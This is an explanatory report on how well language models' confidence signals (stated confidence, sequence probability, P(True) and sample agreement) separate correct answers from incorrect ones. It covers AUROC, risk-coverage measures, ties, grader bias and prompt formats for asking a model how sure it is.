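# How Well Language Models' Confidence Signals Separate Correct Answers from Incorrect Ones

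## The three signals and the ranking task

A confidence signal is a number computed from a language model's own output that should be higher when the model's answer is more likely to be correct. People usually want one because they have too few reviewers to check every answer. A company that runs ten thousand support questions through a model overnight may have people to check five hundred of the answers. Without an answer key, the easiest evidence to get for choosing those five hundred is what the model produced while answering. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), a software library that implements many of these signals, treats low-confidence outputs as rejected, and a person or a stronger model handles those queries instead. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compares signals across 80 models and lists flagging risky outputs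 for human review among their uses.

The three signals are the confidence a model states, the probability it assigned to the text it wrote, and how much its answers agree when someone asks it the same question repeatedly. All three depend on how the model generates text.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. A decoding rule picks one token, and the process repeats until the answer ends. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer each time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so repeated runs can differ. How much they differ depends on the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the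 draw. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, lower values favour the most probable tokens, and 0 amounts to greedy decoding.

A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before its final answer. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, allowed up to 60,000 tokens per run and used each developer's recommended temperature, which was 1.0 for one of their three models and 0.6 for the other two. A lower temperature tends to make answers agree more whether or not they are right, so 80% agreement may not mean the same thing for models run at different temperatures.

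### One question, three numbers

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) includes a sample prompt with the question "Who was the third president of the United States?" and five answers: James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again, and George Washington. The correct answer is Thomas Jefferson. All other numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic.

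Verbalized confidence is a confidence level that the model writes in its reply when the prompt asks for one. For example, the model might answer "Thomas Jefferson" and add "80%". It generates the 80% as text, like the rest of the reply. The decoding process does not tie this number to how often such answers are correct, although training may have done so.

Sequence probability is the product of the probabilities the model assigned to each token as it wrote the answer. Suppose the answer has two tokens, "Thomas" with probability 0.5 and "Jefferson" with probability 0.98 given "Thomas". The sequence probability is 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49. The product shrinks as the answer gets longer, so people often normalize for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which here is the square root of 0.49, or 0.7.

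The product of an answer's token probabilities can be low even when the model has little doubt about the fact. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, point out that token probabilities apply to a particular wording of a claim, so when a claim has many paraphrases, each one can have a low probability. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, give the example of a model asked for the capital of France. If it gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the most likely wording has a probability of only 0.5, but the two wordings that mean Paris add up to 0.9.

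Agreement is the fraction of the five samples that match a given answer. Two of the five are Jefferson, so Jefferson has an agreement of 0.4, and each of the other three names has 0.2.

P(True) is the probability the model gives to the token "True" when a second prompt shows it a proposed answer and asks whether that answer is true. As with verbalized confidence, the model is asked about its answer, but the number comes from the token probabilities. In the presidents prompt, the proposed answer, Monroe, is wrong, so P(True) should be low if the signal works.

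The three signals gave the same answer, Jefferson, scores of 0.8, 0.49 (or 0.7) and 0.4. To decide which answers to review, we only need to compare each score with the scores the same signal gives other answers, so none of them has to be the true chance that the answer is right.

### What access each signal needs

| Signal | What the user must be able to read | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | The generated text | One, or two if the confidence question comes afterwards |
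| Sequence probability | The probability of each generated token | One |
| P(True) | The probability of the token "True" | Two |
| Agreement | The generated text | Several, at a temperature above 0 |

*LM-Polygraph* divides methods into white-box methods, which need the model's internal numbers or at least its token probabilities, and black-box methods, which need only text. The library's documentation rates the computation required as low for plain sequence probability, medium for P(True) because the model has to process its own output a second time, and high for methods that compare repeated samples.

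The choice of signal often depends on what is available rather than on which signal is best. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested commercial chat models, many of which offered no per-token probabilities. It instead estimated the probability of an answer by sampling ten times and counting how often that answer appeared, which this report calls agreement. It also estimated P(True) by sampling. A team that plans to use sequence probability should therefore check whether its provider returns token probabilities, and a reader of published results should check whether a "probability" was calculated from the model's token probabilities or from a count of samples.

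Agreement works with any model that returns text, but with a reasoning model every extra sample is another full chain of steps, as Del and colleagues stress. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, note that all methods based on comparing samples give degenerate results at temperature 0, since every sample is the same. Measuring agreement also requires deciding which answers count as the same. This is trivial for a number or a multiple-choice letter, but free text usually requires a second, smaller model to judge whether two sentences imply each other. Semantic entropy, a measure of spread over meanings, depends on this judgment.

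### Why the order is enough

A reviewer with time to check 200 of 1,000 answers takes the 200 with the lowest confidence scores. Halving every score, or rescaling the scores in any other way that preserves their order, would select the same 200. The review therefore depends on discrimination, which is how well a signal ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, whatever its numerical scale. Calibration is a different property, the match between stated probabilities and observed accuracy. For example, answers given an 80% probability of being correct should be right 80% of the time.

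Suppose a model gives six answers. Four are right, with stated confidences of 99, 98, 97 and 96%, and two are wrong, at 92 and 90%. The model is badly overconfident, since its average stated confidence is about 95% and its accuracy is 67%, but a reviewer who checks the two least confident answers finds both errors. If the model instead stated 67% for every answer, its calibration over the six would be perfect, but the figures would not help the reviewer find the errors. Tian and colleagues make the same point in a footnote about a system that guesses at random between two options and reports 50% every time.

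In their measurements, the better calibrated signal was sometimes worse at ranking answers. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Llama-2-70B-Chat's stated confidence was much better calibrated than agreement among ten samples, with a calibration error of 0.071 against 0.151. But agreement had the larger area under the curve of accuracy against coverage (the share of answers accepted without review), at 0.865 against 0.793. GPT-4 and Claude 1 showed the same reversal, while for GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 stated confidence was better on both measures. Part of the gap in area may come from differences in the answers themselves, because the agreement method submits the most common of ten answers, the other method submits the model's single stated guess, and better answers also increase the area.

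Kadavath and colleagues found that adding worked examples to the prompt improved the calibration of P(True) more than its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Tao and colleagues similarly concluded from their 80 models that good calibration does not necessarily bring good error ranking. Del and colleagues chose AUROC because models often report confidence on a distorted scale and agreement over K samples can only move in steps of 1/K, so neither number should be read literally as a probability.

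A signal's ranking is worth examining before its calibration, because rescaling the scores can repair only the calibration. Given some answers whose correctness is known, one can map the scores onto observed accuracy, as Lin, Trivedi and Sun did for their own scores, which had no natural unit. But if a signal scores errors above correct answers, this rescaling leaves them in the wrong order.

The order of the scores is sometimes not enough. If the rule is to release any answer with less than a 2% chance of error, the scores must translate into accurate probabilities. They must also be comparable when answers from two models, each scored by its own signal, go into a single queue, because 0.7 from one may correspond to 0.9 from the other.

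### Doubt about a question and confidence in an answer

Lin, Trivedi and Sun distinguish two quantities that earlier work often conflated. Uncertainty, U(x), depends only on the question x and measures how widely the model's possible answers vary. Confidence, C(x, s), depends on both the question and a particular answer s. For a bell curve, for example, the variance would be the uncertainty, and the confidence in a value would fall with its distance from the centre, measured in standard deviations.

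In the presidents example, the spread of the five samples is the same whether the answer sent to the customer is Jefferson or Monroe. Agreement with the answer is 0.4 for Jefferson and 0.2 for Monroe. A question-level measure such as spread can therefore identify questions that are hard for a model, but it cannot distinguish between two answers to the same question. This is one reason Tao and colleagues left semantic entropy out of their comparison.

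Lin, Trivedi and Sun drew 20 samples per question on three question-answering datasets and report that answer-level measures generally predict whether an individual answer is right better than question-level measures do, though the margin can be tiny. With LLaMA 2 on TriviaQA, their best answer-level measure scored 93.2 and their question-level measure 93.1. These scores average accuracy over all possible rejection rates, and random rejection scored 76.2. On CoQA, where the questions refer to a given passage, both measures scored 90.2. If each question sends one answer to the queue, and that answer is the one most samples agree on, the two kinds of measure will mostly produce similar orderings. The orderings diverge when several candidate answers to one question compete, or when the answer delivered is an unusual draw.

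An ambiguous question can also produce a wide spread of answers. If asked in 2023 when the Philadelphia Eagles won their latest Super Bowl, a model could reasonably answer 2017 or 2018, because the game was played in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season. If its samples split between the two years, the model would seem uncertain, even though a reviewer would accept both answers.

### Where the signals came from

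Researchers first used agreement between samples to get better answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 worked solutions per problem and took a majority vote on the final answer, which raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on grade-school word problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. They also noticed that the share of samples agreeing with the winning answer correlated with accuracy, and suggested using it to estimate uncertainty. Many papers still call the signal self-consistency, after the name of this method.

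Two months later Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in arithmetic answers, using about 10,000 examples labelled with the model's own accuracy on that type of problem. They were the first to compare this stated confidence with both the probability of the answer and the probability of the token "True". Of the three, stated confidence had the lowest squared error on problems with several right answers and the highest on multiplication and division. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic then showed that models of up to 52 billion parameters could produce a useful P(True) from prompting alone. It helped if the model first saw several of its own samples, though less on code and mathematics than on short answers.

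Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in early 2023 to deal with the paraphrase problem, in which a model can word the same answer in different ways. Tian and colleagues asked chat models to state their confidence as a number, with no extra training, and found these numbers typically better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling.

Most of this early work focused on calibration or accuracy, so it tends to report ranking as a secondary result. The models it tested are also old. Del and colleagues argue that findings from ordinary models may not carry over to reasoning models, because a reasoning model may already consider and discard several candidate answers in a single run, so further runs may add less information.

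Anyone choosing a signal now is better off starting with a set of answers from their own task whose correctness is known, and scoring how well a signal ranks them. They can then obtain each signal that their access to the model allows, narrow the choice by the type of task and the model, and try combinations where one signal alone ranks poorly. Next, they can set a threshold that fits the number of reviewers and the errors the organization can tolerate. The last step is to audit a sample of the answers that passed without review, because a model that learned a false claim from its training data may repeat it in every sampled answer, with high probability and high stated confidence, and no threshold will send that answer to a reviewer.

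## Measuring how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones

Measuring discrimination requires a set of answers, a confidence score for each, and a judgment of whether each is right. In a hypothetical example with ten answers, seven are right and three are wrong. Each answer has two scores, a stated confidence and an agreement count from five samples.

| Signal | Seven right answers | Three wrong answers |
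|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (%) | 95, 95, 95, 95, 90, 90, 80 | 95, 90, 80 |
| Agreement (matching samples out of 5) | 5, 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 3 | 5, 2, 1 |

On each signal, one of the wrong answers ties with four right answers for the top score, so no threshold can separate it from them.

### AUROC

AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one, which here makes 7 × 3 = 21 pairs. A pair counts 1 if the right answer scores higher, ½ if they tie, and 0 if the wrong answer scores higher. AUROC is the total divided by the number of pairs. In symbols, it is P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½P(s⁺ = s⁻), where s⁺ and s⁻ are the scores of a randomly chosen right answer and a randomly chosen wrong answer.

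With stated confidence, the wrong answer at 95% ties with four right answers and ranks above the other three, which gives 2 points. The wrong answer at 90% ranks below four right answers and ties with two, which gives 5 points. The one at 80% ranks below six and ties with one, which gives 6.5. The total is 13.5, so AUROC is 13.5/21 = 0.64. With agreement, the wrong answer that all five samples share again gives 2 points, but the other two rank below every right answer and give 7 each. The total is 16, so AUROC is 16/21 = 0.76.

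Some papers, such as *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (2026), treat incorrect responses as the positive cases and measure how often they receive higher uncertainty than correct ones, which gives the same AUROC. AUROC is also the most common measure, used by about 60% of the papers surveyed in *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026).

Halving every stated confidence turns 95 into 47.5, 90 into 45 and 80 into 40. Every pair keeps its order, so AUROC stays at 0.64, but calibration changes. Before the halving, answers at 95% were right 80% of the time, those at 90% were right 67% of the time and those at 80% were right half the time, so the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 20.5 points. Afterwards the gap is 24.75 points, and the model is underconfident instead of overconfident.

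### Errors caught and the risk that remains

How many errors a team's reviewers will find depends partly on how many answers they have time to check, so an AUROC of 0.76 isn't enough to predict it. Suppose they can check two of the ten answers. The two answers with the lowest stated confidence are both at 80%, and one of them is wrong, so checking those two catches one of the three errors. The two answers with the lowest agreement counts, 1 and 2, are both wrong, so checking them catches two of the three. Checking two answers at random would catch 0.6 errors on average.

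The other eight answers are accepted without review, so coverage is 80%. When stated confidence is used to choose them, two of the eight are wrong, a selective risk of 25%. When agreement is used, one is wrong, a selective risk of 12.5%. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines selective risk more generally as the expected loss over all cases, counting rejected cases as zero, divided by the coverage. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0, this is the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong.

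Repeating the calculation at every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. A dash means that no threshold on that signal produces that coverage.

| Coverage | Selective risk, stated confidence | Selective risk, agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 70% | – | 14.3% |
| 80% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 90% | – | 22.2% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% |

The two signals are equally good at 50% coverage, where the reviewer checks five answers and finds two errors with either signal. When the reviewer uses agreement, checking more than two answers raises the risk among the rest, because the extra checks remove right answers and leave the confident error in a smaller pool.

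AURC summarizes the curve as one number. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) computes it by sorting the answers by confidence, finding the selective risk among the top one, the top two and so on up to all n, and taking the mean. If we average over random orders within each tie, stated confidence has an AURC of 0.229 and agreement has one of 0.196. Random scores would give 0.30 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 0.065.

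The same paper interprets AURC as the expected risk when someone picks the coverage uniformly at random, but few organizations work that way. A team that can review 5% of its answers always operates at 95% coverage, yet AURC gives equal weight to the risk at 10% coverage. For that team, the first number to look at is the share of errors caught in the lowest-scoring 5% of answers.

PRR applies the same idea to outputs with a quality score. It plots the average quality of the remaining outputs against the share rejected, and compares the area under this curve when outputs are rejected by the signal, at random and in a perfect order. PRR is (signal − random)/(perfect − random), where each term is the area for that order, and it is negative if the signal does worse than random rejection. It suits tasks such as translation and summarization, which *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods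 for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) includes alongside question answering.

### When the measures disagree

AURC depends on how accurate the model is as well as on how well the signal ranks. A variant in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) makes the dependence explicit. It divides the accepted errors by all the answers instead of by the accepted ones, and the area under the resulting curve, called AUGRC, has a simple formula:

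AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

Here acc is the accuracy over all answers. In the ten-answer example, the formula gives 0.120 for stated confidence and 0.095 for agreement. A model that is 60% accurate and has a signal with an AUROC of 0.75 gets an AUGRC of 0.14. A model that is 90% accurate and has a signal that ranks answers at random gets 0.05, which looks much better even though the signal is useless for choosing which answers to review. Comparing risk-coverage areas across models therefore cannot show which model's signal ranks answers better unless their accuracies are close.

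*Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that, at equal accuracy, one signal's ROC curve (the curve whose area is AUROC) lies above another's everywhere exactly when its risk-coverage curve is also better everywhere. If the curves cross, AUROC and the area under the risk-coverage curve can still favor different signals.

They usually do so because of errors near the top of the ranking. An error in first place raises the selective risk at every coverage, while an error in last place raises it only when every answer is accepted. With ten answers, the first-place error adds 0.293 to AURC and the last-place error adds 0.010. For large samples, *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) expresses this as a weight of −ln(1 − G) on each error, where G is the share of answers with lower confidence. The weight grows without limit as G approaches 1.

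Two signals with the same AUROC can suit different uses. Suppose signals A and B each rank the same ten answers from most to least confident, without ties, and three of the answers are wrong. A puts the wrong answers in places 1, 9 and 10, and B puts them in places 5, 7 and 8. Both have an AUROC of 14/21 = 0.67, but A's AURC is 0.324, which is worse than random, and B's is 0.166. B is the better choice for someone who accepts only the few most confident answers. However, a reviewer with time to check only the two least confident answers should use A, which would catch two errors where B would catch none.

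AUROC can also overstate how useful a signal is when errors are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a reviewer checks the 100 lowest-scoring answers, which include 15 of the wrong ones. The reviewer catches 75% of the errors while checking under 9% of the right answers, and a ROC curve shows only those two rates. But 85 of the 100 answers checked were right. The precision-recall curve reflects this because it plots the share of flagged answers that are wrong against the share of errors caught. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the area under this curve as the preferred measure for imbalanced data. The chance level for that area is the error rate, so values from datasets with different error rates are not directly comparable.

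Partial credit is a harder problem for AUROC, which requires every answer to be marked either right or wrong. For example, four answers might have credits of 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and confidences of 90, 70, 80 and 60. AUROC is 0.75 if the pass mark is 0.5, but 1 if the pass mark is 0.3 or 0.7. One solution is to count concordant pairs, in which the better answer has the higher confidence, as *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* does for graded errors. Five of the six pairs here are concordant, which gives 0.83 without a pass mark. AURC and PRR can be computed directly from graded scores.

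### Ties

Language models often state the same confidence for many different answers. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) reports that Qwen3-32B used only eight confidence values when classifying the sentiment of movie reviews in the SST-2 dataset, and gave more than half of the reviews exactly 95%. This leaves few possible thresholds for rejecting low-confidence classifications. One threshold rejected 23.6% of the classifications and gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest. Reaching 98% would have required the next threshold, which rejected 39.7% and raised accuracy to only 98.7%.

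Ties also make the metrics sensitive to how the code handles them. In the ten-answer example, 7 of the 21 pairs tie on stated confidence. The AUROC would be 0.48 if those ties counted as losses and 0.81 if they counted as wins. A script that sorts the answers and leaves tied ones in file order can produce a value anywhere in that range, depending on whether the right answers come first. The half-point rule removes this dependence on file order and gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5 to a signal that returns the same number for every answer.

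The area under the accuracy-rejection curve has a similar weakness. This curve plots accuracy among the accepted answers against the share rejected. It is the risk-coverage curve with both axes reversed, so a larger area is better. Between two thresholds, the code can join the points with a straight line (linear interpolation) or keep accuracy constant until the next threshold (stepwise). Merdjanovska and colleagues computed the area both ways for Qwen3-32B, averaging over four classification datasets.

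| Signal | Linear area (rank) | Stepwise area (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.808 (1) | 0.683 (5) |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 (2) | 0.713 (4) |
| Stated confidence for the better of two guesses | 0.757 (3) | 0.731 (2) |
| Mean stated confidence over four samples | 0.741 (4) | 0.734 (1) |
| Probability of the label token | 0.723 (5) | 0.723 (3) |

Agreement, called consistency sampling in the paper, went from best to worst even though none of the scores had changed. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it fell from first to last of four.

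The likely cause is the right-hand end of the curve, where accuracy is set to 100% by convention once every answer has been rejected. Four samples can produce only a few agreement levels, and on an easy classification task all four will agree for most answers. Suppose 85% of answers tie at the top level and 68% of those are right. A straight line from that point to the 100% corner gives an average accuracy of 84% over that stretch. A reviewer's actual accuracy would stay at 68%, because they could only choose among the tied answers at random.

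Choosing at random within a tied group makes some of the in-between points lower down the ranking reachable, so the stepwise curve slightly understates what a team can achieve if it is willing to split the group. But agreement also has the lowest AUROC in this study, at 0.573 against 0.661 for plain stated confidence. AUROC does not depend on the convention at the corner, so the linear result, rather than the stepwise one, looks like the artefact. With more than four samples there would be fewer ties, and agreement might not rank last.

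Merdjanovska and colleagues found that several research groups had computed the area under this curve with a general-purpose function from scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, that interpolates linearly. They also found that the PRR code in LM-Polygraph sets a threshold at every answer, even where several answers share a score, which they judged to be close to linear interpolation. Published areas and PRR values for stated confidence or small-sample agreement may therefore be too high. Two quick checks are to count the distinct scores and to calculate the share of answers with the top score.

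### Which answer to grade

All of these measures need a label for each answer, so when a model has produced several answers to a question, the evaluator must choose which one to grade. Researchers choose differently. Del and colleagues grade the majority answer and average stated confidence over only the samples that gave it. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) grades the first response generated. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of methods for detecting false answers, computed the signals from ten samples drawn at temperature 1.0 and graded a separate answer generated at temperature 0.1.

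The answer that is graded and scored should be the one the user will receive. Suppose the first of five samples is wrong and the other four agree on the right answer. If the system returns the first sample, it makes an error with a score of 0.2, the share of samples that gave that answer. If it returns the majority answer, it is correct with a score of 0.8. Pairing the first sample's label with the majority answer's score would record an error at 0.8 that no user would see. A comparison of two signals should also use the same answers for both, which Tian and colleagues' comparison on TriviaQA did not.

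Some responses will have no usable answer or score because the model hit its token limit, refused, or ignored the requested format. Del and colleagues discarded badly formatted samples and then dropped the questions that had no valid sample left, which were less than 1% of all questions. The way a study handles unusable responses hardly affects the results at that rate, but at higher rates it can affect them more than the choice of signal does.

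If the ten-answer example included two more responses, both unreadable, the AUROC of stated confidence would depend on how the evaluation treated them. If the evaluation drops them, the AUROC stays at 0.64, but in practice someone has to deal with both, which would use up the entire review budget. If it marks them wrong and gives them the lowest score, the AUROC rises to 27.5/35 = 0.79, although the signal separates the readable answers no better than before. The most informative report gives the AUROC on readable answers, the number of unreadable ones, and the number of errors caught with the review budget that remains after the unreadable ones are handled.

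Discarding individual samples also changes agreement. If two of five samples are unreadable and the other three match, agreement is 3/3 if the unreadable samples are discarded and 3/5 if they are counted. Discarding them gives the answer the highest possible agreement score, even though unreadable samples may mean that the model had difficulty with the question, which may itself be a sign of error.

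### How precise the estimate is

The precision of an AUROC depends largely on the size of the smaller group, which is usually the wrong answers. Removing the one wrong answer with full agreement from the example raises agreement's AUROC from 0.76 to 1. In a test set of 500 answers with 15 errors, a single error can still shift the AUROC, though by less.

Several answers to the same question are not independent evidence. If a question is obscure, all its answers may be wrong with low scores, and counting each one separately makes the confidence interval for AUROC too narrow. A bootstrap clustered by question corrects for this. Each repetition draws questions at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set, keeps all the answers to each question drawn, and recomputes AUROC. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the values is the 95% confidence interval.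 Two signals can be compared by computing the AUROC of both in each repetition and taking the interval of the difference, which is usually narrower than the two separate intervals would suggest.

Published intervals often leave out the variation that would come from using new questions. Del and colleagues, for example, kept the questions fixed and redrew the sampled answers, so their intervals measure only how much the result would vary if the models answered the same questions again. Even that variation can be large. For a single stated confidence, the AUROC (on a scale of 100) was 66.4 ± 7.6 on 60 competition mathematics problems, compared with 68.7 ± 1.3 on 1,319 grade-school problems.

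### Deciding what counts as right

Checking a multiple-choice letter or a final number against the key is nearly mechanical, though lucky guesses count as correct, which limits the AUROC any signal can reach. Free text needs a grader, which is usually software when there are thousands of answers. The older method measures word overlap. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference, divides its length by the length of each, and combines the two fractions into a score from 0 to 1. Researchers then pick a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5, above which an answer counts as correct.

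If the reference for the earlier question about the third president is "Thomas Jefferson", the answer "The third president of the United States was Thomas Jefferson" scores 0.33, because only two of its ten words match. Adding "who served from 1801 to 1809" lowers the score to 0.22, so a threshold of 0.3 would count this correct answer as wrong. The wrong answer "Thomas Paine" scores 0.5 and would count as correct.

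Other graders compare numerical representations of the two texts, test whether the reference logically implies the answer, or ask a language model to judge. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches and ROUGE-L with human labels on 900 answers to 300 questions. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two human annotators reached 0.81 on a shared subset. ROUGE-L scored only 0.35 to 0.47, even with thresholds fitted to this kind of data, and most of its errors were wrong answers marked as correct. The best-fitting thresholds were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the usual 0.3 or 0.5. The strict implication test was close to chance, and nearly all its errors were rejections of answers that people had accepted.

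The model judges did better, but GPT-5.4's performance depended on its instructions. The study distinguishes true answers from answers that the reference fully supports, since a correct answer can include a true detail that a short reference omits. When the prompt asked for support from the reference, GPT-5.4 wrongly rejected 144 of 300 answers from Mistral-7B, and its kappa was 0.02. When the prompt told it to reject only contradictions and false specifics, its kappa rose to 0.62. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 0.7 with either prompt. Choosing a stronger model or one from a well-known developer therefore does not guarantee that the judge will interpret an ambiguous instruction as intended. A single annotator supplied the human labels, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

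### When the grader and the signal share a bias

Grading mistakes do less harm when they are unrelated to the signal. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) show in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that such mistakes add noise and at worst move AUROC towards 0.5, without favouring any method. If a fraction a of the answers marked right are right, and a fraction b of those marked wrong are wrong, AUROC's distance from 0.5 is multiplied by a + b − 1. With a = 0.95 and b = 0.85, a true AUROC of 0.80 would measure as 0.74. This factor is the same for every signal, so their ranking doesn't change.

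Labeling mistakes can make a signal look better than it is when the mistakes and the signal depend on the same thing. Length is the best-documented case. Sequence probability falls as an answer gets longer, and so does word overlap, as the Jefferson example showed. A long correct answer will then get a low confidence score and a "wrong" label, and the evaluation counts this as a success for the signal.

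Suppose there are 100 answers, half short and half long, and 60% of each half are right. A signal that gives every short answer the same high score and every long answer the same low score has a true AUROC of 0.5. If the grader judges the short answers perfectly but marks all the long ones wrong, the signal's measured AUROC rises to 0.86.

Santilli and colleagues tested for this with seven graders, eight signals, four models and four datasets. The ranking of the signals depended on the grader. Answer length, included as a baseline, was competitive under graders based on word overlap or text similarity but came last under model judges. Four people also labeled each of 450 answers. Model judges agreed best with these labels, followed by a version of ROUGE-L that ignores answer length. However, that version can give a model credit for listing several candidate answers if one of them is right.

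The choice of correctness labels can have a large effect on published results. *The Illusion of Progress* scored the same signals against two sets of labels, one from ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 and one from GPT-4o-mini. With Mistral-7B on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, the AUROC of perplexity (a length-normalized form of sequence probability) fell from 0.852 with the ROUGE-L labels to 0.584 with the GPT-4o-mini labels. The paper reports this as a drop of 45.9%, but it divides by the lower value. Relative to the starting value, the drop is 31%. Semantic entropy fell less, from 0.836 to 0.729, and moved from fourth to first among the six methods.

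Not every score was inflated. With Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, perplexity and semantic entropy both scored higher under the model judge than under ROUGE. But word overlap can easily mislead. In a further experiment, repeating the sentences of Mistral's answers on NQ-Open raised the AUROC measured against ROUGE labels from 0.852 to 0.964, even though the factual content had not changed.

The paper justifies the switch to a model judge with 200 answers, each labelled by three people. Agreement with the human labels was 0.72 for the judge and 0.14 for ROUGE. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the judge and ROUGE disagreed, so the figures overstate how often ROUGE fails on ordinary answers. They are still good evidence about which to trust when the two conflict.

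A model judge can also share biases with a signal. Valjakka's first prompt penalized true additions, so it would tend to reject longer answers and bring back the length problem. Santilli and colleagues warn about using one model both to grade answers and to compute the signal, since whatever misleads it in one role may mislead it in the other. P(True) computed with the judge's own model would be an example. They also suggest that writing style could influence both a judge's verdict and a stated confidence, though they did not test this.

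Researchers can therefore pick a grader that favors their own method. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) did this deliberately and could improve the rank of individual methods just by changing how correctness was decided. Its reference labels average over several model judges, because a single judge's label can change with the prompt, the model family, or a repeat run. *Position* (2026) also reports that flaws in the grader make the ranking of methods unstable. A claim that one signal beats another is stronger if it holds under at least two graders of different kinds.

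Before relying on a judge for a new task, it makes sense to label some answers by hand and check where the judge goes wrong as well as how often. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* checked its judge on 100 answers and found less than 6% disagreement with a person. That suggests the overall error rate is low, but five or fewer disagreements are too few to show whether the mistakes cluster among long or low-scoring answers. A better sample has equal numbers of high-scoring and low-scoring answers, with short and long ones in each group. If the judge wrongly rejects far more low-scoring answers than high-scoring ones, the measured AUROC is probably too high.

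## Asking the model how sure it is

People ask a model for its confidence in several ways, which differ in cost and in how well the scores rank answers.

### Ways to ask

| Format | Sample prompt | Cost beyond the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Number with the answer | Answer the question, then state the probability (0–100) that your answer is correct. | A few tokens |
| Number in a second turn | *After the answer:* How likely is it, from 0 to 100, that your answer is right? Reply with a number only. | A second call |
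| Several guesses | Give your two best answers and the probability that each one is correct. | A second short answer |
| Verbal scale | *After the answer:* Rate your answer as almost certain, likely, even odds, unlikely or almost certainly wrong. | A second call |
| Hedging scored by another model | *To the other model:* How certain does this answer sound, from 0 to 100? | A call to the other model |
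| P(True) | Question: … Proposed answer: … Is the proposed answer true or false? | A second call, and access to token probabilities |

On classification tasks with Qwen3-32B, Merdjanovska and colleagues found that asking for a label and a confidence number used 1.7 times as many tokens as asking for the label alone, and asking for two guesses used 2.3 times as many. The ratios are high because a label is only a word or two. When the model reasoned before answering, asking for the number added at most 30% more tokens.

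Asking for confidence in a second turn takes more compute, but the request cannot change an answer the model has already given. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) uses this format. Its prompt defines 0, 70 and 100 and forbids any output except the number, which makes the number easy to extract.

Tian and colleagues proposed asking for several guesses. In Merdjanovska's tests, asking for two guesses instead of one raised AUROC from 0.661 to 0.689 with Qwen3-32B and from 0.691 to 0.710 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024) used a single guess because it was competitive with the more complex formats in many combinations of model, dataset and measure. The probabilities given for separate guesses can also add up to more than 100%. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) avoids this by asking for one probability distribution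 over the candidate answers. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many fields, this method gave better scores relative to the number of tokens used than asking for a single number or separate guesses.

A verbal scale works only if the model has an answer to rate. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, tried a ten-step verbal scale on seven small models, and five fell below 5% accuracy on trivia questions. The printed instruction refers to "the answer above" but never tells the model to answer, which probably explains the low accuracy better than the verbal scale does. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses a verbal scale after the model has answered and reports an AUROC of 0.71 for Google's Gemma.

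A second model can estimate confidence by scoring hedges such as "I think" or "possibly". This method suits stored answers because the hedges are already in the text. But the score depends on how the second model rates the hedges and on the first model's writing style, which may have little to do with accuracy.

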